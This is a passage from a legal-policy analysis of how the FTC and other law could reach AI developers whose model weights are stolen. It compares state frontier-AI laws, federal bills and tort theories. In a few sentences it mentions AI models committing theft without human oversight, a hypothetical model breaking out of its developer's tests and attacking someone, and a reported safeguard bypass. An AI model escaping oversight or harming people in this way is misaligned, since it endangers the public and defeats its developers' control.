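The FTC's two conditions from 1980 were that a policy be stated in formal sources and be widely shared. A policy drawn from "the general sense of the national values" fails the first condition, and the decision of a single state or court fails the second. The FTC had relied on the refund rule for repossessed cars, which was the law in 49 states.

Even an established policy may not help the Commission much. A law against burglary is good evidence that burglary is harmful, but it does not show that a shopkeeper who left the door unlocked has wronged anyone. The Commission therefore also has to ask whether each policy concerns harm to individuals and whether it puts a duty on developers.

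### The state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 comes closest to what the Commission needs. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on ten topics. One topic, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law also counts the "storage" of a model among the activities that can create a catastrophic risk.

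SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by publishing a framework that promises little and following it. But if the framework promised that two people would approve every full copy of the weights, and one engineer could make a copy alone, the developer would have violated a state statute. The Commission could cite that violation as evidence that the practice was unreasonable, and the statute would provide the source in established law that the Eleventh Circuit demanded in *LabMD*. SB 53's focus on unreleased weights also helps the Commission's case, because stealing those models gives a thief the longest head start.

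The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording on weights and requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same topics. Governor Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

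The amendment weakens the Commission's case. As Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains, the bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report any theft of weights that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final version follows California, where a theft of weights is by itself a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Both laws also require developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, but this covers only a few situations, such as an AI model committing theft without meaningful human oversight and causing more than $1 billion in losses in a single incident.

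Under these definitions, the developer in the outage case would have to report the theft once it learned that patients had died as a result. In the fraud case it probably wouldn't, because criminals were directing the model and the losses came from many separate frauds. In the silent case it would have nothing to report. A developer could fairly argue that the two legislatures did not consider the loss of weights an injury in itself.

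On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to act, and its law also requires developers to publish their protections for weights. Law firms disagree about when that duty starts. DLA Piper (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for its audit requirements, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the published framework.

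Three states, with about a fifth of the country's population, are more than the "single state" the FTC ruled out, but far fewer than 49. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of an "emerging consensus" on safety frameworks and points to similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. That consensus is not yet established, and in December 2026 only California's law is in force. For now a judge should treat these laws as modest evidence of what careful developers do, and as weaker evidence of how much harm a theft causes.

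### The federal export rule, memorandum and bill

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a short-lived rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted models with published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one. The administration evidently saw little sense in controlling a model once anyone could download an equally capable one.

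But in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department objected to the burden of the whole rule, most of which concerned chips, so the decision does not show that the government considered controlling weights and decided against it, as a developer would argue. The rule also governed where a company could send its weights and had few requirements for how well it had to guard them at home. Still, the Commission cannot call the policy established, because the government abandoned it before anyone had to comply.

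On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. The office found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", as quoted by CNAS. The memorandum is about distillation, not the theft of weights, and it is not a statute or a court decision. In it, the office promised help for American companies and consequences for the foreign entities, but did not specify what security developers should have.

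Despite its title, H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), again mostly concerns distillation. The "theft" it covers is extracting the technical features of closed American models. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would publicly list attackers and make them eligible for export restrictions and sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026. The last recorded step came in June, when its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding its text to another House bill in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

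The committee's unanimous vote shows broad agreement, but it did not make the bill law. Even if Congress enacted the bill, the statute would declare a threat to "the national security and foreign policy interests of the United States", which is a collective harm.

The Commission could still use the memorandum as ordinary evidence of fact, because subsection (n)'s requirement that policies be established does not apply to facts. An official finding that Chinese companies go to great lengths to acquire American AI capabilities helps show that someone has a motive to steal weights. It is weak evidence that the companies would succeed, and no evidence that they would then harm consumers.

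### Espionage and computer-crime law

The criminal law on theft easily meets the FTC's two conditions. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a federal crime to steal trade secrets, with heavier penalties when the thief means to benefit a foreign government. Nearly every state also has its own trade-secret law. Just Security notes that it is a novel question whether the answers a distiller collects are trade secrets. Weights fit the definition much better, since a company keeps them secret and that secrecy makes them valuable.

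But trade-secret law protects the owner, who is the defendant in an unfairness case. The 1996 Act requires the owner to have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret only as a condition of protection, so a careless owner loses its claim against the thief but owes nothing to the public. The requirement could still put a developer in an awkward position. To help prosecutors convict the thief, the developer would have to maintain that its measures were reasonable, and evidence that they were not would help both the thief and the Commission.

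The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is more useful. It lists harms that make certain offences more serious, including financial losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and interference with a patient's medical care. Federal law has thus long treated disrupted medical care as a grave harm to individuals. This supports the Commission in the outage case, although most judges would consider 30 deaths serious even without the statute.

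The same list includes damage to government computers used for national defence. Congress evidently knew how to name national-security harm separately from harm to individuals when it wanted to cover both, but it named only injury to consumers in subsection (n).

| Policy | Status in December 2026 | Who bears the duty or penalty | Established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers | Formal, but not yet widely shared |
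| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | Developers | Formal, but not yet widely shared |
| Export rule on weights | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Exporters | No |
| NSTM-4 | White House memorandum | Foreign distillers | No |
| H.R. 8283 | Bill; last recorded step June 2026 | Foreign distillers | No |
| Economic Espionage Act | In force since 1996 | Thieves | Yes |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | In force since 1986 | Hackers | Yes |

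The firmly established policies punish thieves, while those that impose duties on developers are new and exist in only a few states. No federal statute requires developers to secure their model weights on the ground that theft would endanger the public.

### Policies that favour light regulation

A developer can also cite federal policy in its defense. President Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 made enhancing American dominance in AI national policy. The AI Action Plan that followed encourages open models. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the plan also tells the Commission to review investigations begun under the previous administration for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic appears to have begun under the present administration, so that instruction does not cover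 it, but a commissioner would be unlikely to ignore the principle behind it.

DiResta concludes that the FTC now brings most of its AI cases over false claims. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their models away from accurate answers, and it treated even that as deception. This suggests that the FTC is more likely to act against a developer that lied about its security than against one that merely had bad security.

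In December 2025 the President also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains good evidence in court. But the Commission would be in an awkward position if it relied on laws the President had told other agencies to challenge.

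Like NSTM-4, the Action Plan and the executive orders fail the FTC's conditions because they are statements by one administration. The developer would point out that the FTC was less strict in 1980 about policies that favour a defendant. It promised to reconsider a charge if "statutes or other sources of public policy" allowed the practice, and an executive plan might count as one of those other sources.

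However, none of these documents excuses weak security, and the Action Plan recommends that the government work with developers to protect their innovations from hackers and disloyal employees. The administration wants both better security and fewer lawsuits. The FTC wrote in 1980 that it could act despite conflicting policies if it had strong evidence of net injury to consumers. In the fraud case, that evidence would come from the victims.

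### Who decides what the statute means

The Commission might read subsection (n) to let it give national-security policy a lot of weight. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer have to accept such a reading just because it is reasonable.

The Supreme Court still allows Congress to give an agency discretion by using a flexible word, such as "reasonable", and judges then enforce the limits of that discretion. The Commission would argue that "unfair" is such a word. Judge Tjoflat wrote in LabMD that Congress had "intentionally left development of the term 'unfair' to the Commission", and he cited a 1986 Supreme Court decision giving "some deference" to the Commission's judgment that a practice is unfair.

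That argument does not extend to subsection (n), which Congress wrote to limit the FTC's discretion. The questions of whether a citizen of a less secure country is an injured consumer and whether public policy has become a primary basis for finding a practice unfair both concern those limits. The FTC conceded in a footnote to its 1980 letter that the courts ultimately decide what "unfairness" means.

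Judges may still respect an agency's reading of a statute if it is long-standing and consistent. The 1980 letter has a strong claim to that respect because Congress copied much of it. A new theory about stolen weights would have almost no claim to it if the Commission first announced the theory in a complaint against an AI company.

The Commission has more freedom in finding facts. When it decides a case through its own administrative process, an appeals court must accept its factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. Tjoflat described that standard as more than a "scintilla" of evidence but less than a preponderance. The Commission should therefore use policy to support findings of fact, for example that criminals can do serious damage with a model that is good at hacking. Whether a loss to national security is a loss to consumers would remain a legal question, even if the Commission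 called its answer a finding of fact.

### Whether stolen weights are a major question

The developer would also invoke the major-questions doctrine. The Supreme Court has been especially sceptical of agencies that use an old power to regulate outside their own field. In 2021 it stopped the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from suspending evictions under a 1944 law that mentions fumigation and pest extermination. In 2022 it blocked a rule from the workplace-safety agency that would have required about 84 million employees to get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take regular tests. Later that year, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, it reasoned that Congress is unlikely to assign a policy judgment to an agency with no particular expertise in it.

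Defence and intelligence agencies are the right bodies to judge how much a rival state gains from a stolen model. The Commission's lawyers and economists know about advertising, credit and fraud. If its case depended on the military balance with China, the Commission would be acting outside its expertise, as the CDC did when it regulated landlords, and would probably lose.

The Commission would reply that data security has been part of its ordinary work for decades. In 2005, it brought its first data-security case based on unfairness alone, against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club. In the Wyndham case, the hotel company argued that Congress would not have passed narrower laws on financial and children's data if the Commission already had general authority over cybersecurity. The Third Circuit disagreed, finding that those laws added to the Commission's powers and did not imply that it had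 none before.

The reply is persuasive about the practice, and the stakes of one order are modest. The $400 million upgrade is less than 1% of the roughly $50 billion the Supreme Court used as a measure of the eviction ban's economic impact.

But the Commission's earlier data-security cases were mostly about personal information, and model weights are not records about individuals. A developer could concede that the Commission may police careless handling of customers' data but deny that this makes it the regulator of dangerous technology. It could add that Congress is still deciding who that regulator should be. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Courts usually give little weight to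 bills that have not passed, although in *West Virginia* the Supreme Court noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to adopt a similar programme.

The Commission therefore faces a trade-off in drafting its complaint, because every paragraph about foreign adversaries makes the harm look graver but the case less like consumer protection. In the fraud case, the complaint could omit national security without weakening the case, because the victims' bank records prove the injury. In the outage case, it would have to mention the foreign state to explain who attacked the hospitals. The Commission could rely on the FBI for that evidence, if the bureau was willing to disclose it, and ask the judge to decide only whether the developer's poor security had led to the patients' deaths.

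## Other law for the harms the test cannot reach

The silent case fails the unfairness test because it has no injured consumer, and national-security evidence cannot change that. Some other laws instead require proof of a misled customer, a weakened market or an injured person of any kind, and a few require no victim.

### Deception

A deception charge requires a misleading claim or omission about something "material", which the Commission's 1983 policy statement defines as likely to affect consumers' choices. The Commission does not have to prove separately that anyone lost money or that a theft was likely.

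If the developer in the test cases had told customers that no single employee could copy its weights, when any of 900 could, the claim would be false in all three cases. The Commission could act on it before any theft.

The Commission presumes that express claims are material, but the developer could try to rebut that presumption by arguing that its customers did not care about weight security. Someone who pays for a chatbot loses nothing obvious if a foreign state copies the model, because the chatbot works as well as before. The Commission's best witnesses would be business customers who had asked about weight security before signing a contract, perhaps because they had paid to train a version of the model on their own confidential records. A vague boast about "industry-leading security" would be much harder to prove false than a specific claim.

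This theory suits the present Commission. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agency told the Senate that it was encouraging growth in AI by "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". One of its examples was Workado, which advertised nearly 99% accuracy for an AI-text detector that the Commission alleged was no better than a coin flip. DiResta describes a case against companies that claimed their advertising service listened to conversations through people's devices, when they were really reselling email lists. But those false claims were about what customers were paying for, and a claim about weight security usually isn't.

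A deception order may also do little for the public, because the developer could comply by deleting the claim without changing how it protects the weights. A developer that made no claims would have none to delete, although laws like SB 53 now make it harder for large developers to avoid making them.

### Unfair methods of competition

The FTC Act separately bans "unfair methods of competition". Subsection (n) restricts only the Commission's power over unfair acts and practices, so a competition case does not need an injured consumer, though it does need harm to competition.

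The Commission could argue that a developer who skips the $400 million upgrade gains an unfair advantage over rivals who pay for it. If enough customers moved to that developer, its rivals would have to cut their own security to keep up. But competition law normally encourages companies to cut their costs and prices. A thief who sold cheap access to the stolen model would more obviously be competing unfairly, but the Commission has little power over a criminal gang or a foreign state.

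Until 2021 the Commission's policy was to use this power much as it would use ordinary antitrust law. It adopted a broader policy in November 2022. Langer and Benjamin (2023) explain that the newer policy uses a sliding scale that combines how unfair the conduct looks with how far it tends to harm competitive conditions, and they expect courts to resist it. In a 1984 case about makers of petrol additives, the Second Circuit required evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. A developer with weak security could offer saving money and letting its researchers work faster as legitimate business reasons.

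The 2022 statement appears to still be in effect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) criticised it in April and proposed a different approach, and the Commission does not seem to have withdrawn the statement since. One commissioner, Mark Meador, has set out an ambitious plan to use the competition power more often, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*, but a case about stolen weights would be a strange place to start.

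### State laws that keep the older test

In 2023, Langer and Benjamin counted 28 states with their own versions of the FTC Act. Courts in 16 of them still applied the three factors the Commission had listed in 1964. Any one factor can be enough, so a practice can be unfair because it offends public policy, even if the policy is only within the "penumbra" of an established legal concept.

Whether the law requires an injury depends on who sues. In Connecticut, for example, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but the state's attorney general does not need to show such a loss. Private plaintiffs there can also sue a company they have never dealt with. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued the maker of the rifle over its marketing, and the state's supreme court held that they did not need a business relationship with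 the company. The company's insurers later settled for $73 million. The families in the outage case could cite that ruling, although it concerned advertisements the gun maker had chosen to run, and the developer was merely careless.

In the silent case, an attorney general could argue that leaving powerful weights unguarded offends the policy behind the espionage laws. A judge might reply that those laws punish thieves, or that protecting the country's military lead is not a state's job. The developer would add that 23 of these statutes tell courts to give weight to the FTC's interpretations, and that the FTC abandoned the older test in 1980. But in the more than forty years since, courts in the 16 states have not followed the FTC. The attorney general's argument would therefore be respectable but untested.

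Congress might block the use of state law. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a House draft that would suspend state regulation of AI for three years. A general state consumer statute might survive, depending on the final wording.

### Negligence and public nuisance

A negligence claim needs an injured person, but that person need not be a consumer. The pedestrian hit by a hacked delivery robot could sue whether or not she had bought anything.

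She would first have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals, but courts make exceptions for those who leave dangerous things within a criminal's reach. In *Jupin v. Kask* (2006), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a homeowner owed a duty to a police officer who was shot with a gun taken from her house. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck unlocked with the key in the ignition, and a thief ran someone over with it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held the truck's owner liable, relying on a traffic rule that required drivers to lock their vehicles. Many other courts have refused to hold owners responsible for what car thieves do. A statute requiring developers to secure their weights would probably help victims as the traffic rule did in *Ross*.

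Even if the developer owed a duty, negligence law would mainly help the families in the outage case, because it seldom covers purely financial losses like those in the fraud case.

Public nuisance fits collective harm better. It covers unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as the use of a road or river, and a government can sue without naming an individual victim. But in 2008 Rhode Island's supreme court threw out a verdict against lead paint makers because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. A developer also has no control over a stolen copy of its model.

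The state would do better to sue before a theft, while the developer still controls the weights. Courts have long been willing to treat large stores of gunpowder near homes as a nuisance and order them moved. Applying the same reasoning to model weights assumes that a judge would regard them as equally dangerous. Courts have also become wary of stretching nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against an opioid maker, partly because it did not want nuisance law to become a way of regulating any product.

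### How Congress dealt with data sales to foreign adversaries

Congress faced a similar gap when companies were selling Americans' personal data to buyers in hostile countries. The FTC could call such a sale unfair only by proving injury to the people whose data was sold, but legislators were also worried about harm to the country. Just Security's *The FTC's Concerning Inaction on a New Data Protection Law* describes their concern that entities in China and other adversary nations were buying sensitive information about Americans, including members of the military.

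The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars data brokers from selling or otherwise making available sensitive data about identifiable Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to any entity those countries control. The data include health, financial and location records, passwords and Social Security numbers. Congress told the FTC to treat a violation as a breach of one of the agency's own rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC therefore has to prove the transfer but none of the conditions of the unfairness test, which Congress settled in advance for every case. Congress also allowed fines for a first offence, at just over $50,000 per violation, according to MLex.

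The law doesn't apply to stolen weights, because weights are not records about individuals and a developer whose weights are stolen has not sold them. The law is still useful as a template.

In February 2026 the FTC wrote to 13 data brokers to remind them of their duties under PADFAA, but it does not appear to have filed a case under the law. The law's drafting may be part of the reason. Just Security's *Before Enforcing the New Foreign Data Law (PADFAA), Congress Must Fix These* argues that the law is nearly impossible to enforce responsibly. It objects that a broker can break the law without knowing who the buyer is, and that the definition of a company "controlled by a foreign adversary" is too broad.

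### What a weight-security statute would say

One bill already contains much of what such a statute would need. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in July, would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unpublished weights. Unlike SB 53, it would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for these frameworks. It would treat any theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. This duty would apply in the silent case.

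The table compares the 2024 law and the bill with a narrower statute that Congress could write about weights alone.

| | 2024 data law | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Weight-security statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Keep Americans' sensitive data from adversaries | Publish and follow a security framework | Maintain listed protections for unpublished weights |
| Who it covers | Data brokers | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers whose unpublished models are more capable than any free one |
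| Trigger | A transfer | A broken framework or a late report | A missing protection, with or without a theft |
| Maximum penalty | Just over $50,000 per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |
| Enforcer | FTC | US and state attorneys general | FTC, using Commerce Department standards |

The statute should list the measures it requires, like those in the sample order, so that a violation would not depend on what is reasonable or on the military balance with China. It would also avoid the complaint that companies can break the 2024 law unknowingly, because a developer knows, or can easily find out, how many of its staff can copy the weights.

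The penalty has to exceed what a developer saves by ignoring the law. The $400 million upgrade costs about $1.1 million a day, so a developer with one continuing violation could pay the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine and still save money. A fine of $2 million a day would exceed the savings.

Deciding which developers to cover is harder. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of computing operations as SB 53, and it would let the Commerce Department raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, the department could not bring them under the Act. A test based on capability would avoid this problem, but developers and regulators would argue over how to measure capability.

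The general case against a weight-security statute is that it would solve only one problem. It would not cover a thief who took the know-how behind a model but not the weights, or a model that broke out of its developer's tests and attacked someone. Like the sample order, it would need regular updating, and a developer could avoid it by publishing its weights. The 2024 law also shows that Congress can give the FTC a clear ban to enforce and still see few results.

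### Amending the unfairness test

Congress could instead change subsection (n) to cover substantial injury "to consumers or to the public". The change would add only four words and would also cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The FTC could then bring the silent case without having to treat the armed forces as consumers.

But the word "consumers" is the main limit that keeps pollution and tax evasion outside the FTC's authority. Without it, the Commission would mostly be weighing one public interest against another, which is the power it lost after the 1970s. Even then, the silent case would probably fail, because the Commission would still have to prove that the harm was likely and greater than the cost of preventing it.

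Congress could limit the amendment to national-security harm from stolen AI models, but the result would be a weight-security law without a clear duty or a penalty for a first offence. The separate statute is the better choice. Its narrowness is a drawback, but Congress can pass another law when another danger appears, and a general power over public harm would be much harder to take back.

### Other federal proposals

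Most of the other bills of 2026 deal with dangerous models more than with stolen ones. Senator Mark Warner's bill would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) their weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Giving the NSA the weights would also create another copy that could be stolen. The American AI Security Act, introduced in September, would require the NSA to test powerful models before release. Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a dangerous model, but the order would not affect a thief's copy.

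A Senate bill from Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the NSA write guidance on protecting AI systems from foreign theft, including procedures for model weights, PYMNTS reports. Developers would not have to follow the guidance, but it could give the FTC or a negligence plaintiff the accepted security standard they now lack.

The government can already restrict weights through export controls, which do not depend on consumer injury. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models, after someone found a way around their safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Such an order, like the withdrawn export rule of 2025, does little to make a developer protect its weights from theft.

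### Routes for the three test cases

The last two rows apply only if Congress acts.

| Route | What someone must prove | Fraud case | Outage case | Silent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A false claim that matters to customers | Open if the developer made one | Open if the developer made one | Open if the developer made one |
| Unfair competition | Harm to competition | Weak | Weak | Weak |
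| State law, older test | Offence to public policy; private plaintiffs also need a loss | Good | Good | Possible for an attorney general, but untested |
| Negligence | Duty, carelessness, causation and damage | Weak, because the losses are financial | Good for patients' families | Closed |
| Public nuisance | Interference with a public right | Weak after the theft | Weak after the theft | Weak; better before the theft |
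| Weight-security statute | A missing protection | Open | Open | Open |
| Amended subsection (n) | Likely harm to the public that outweighs the benefits | Adds little | Adds some collective harm | Possible, but very hard to prove |
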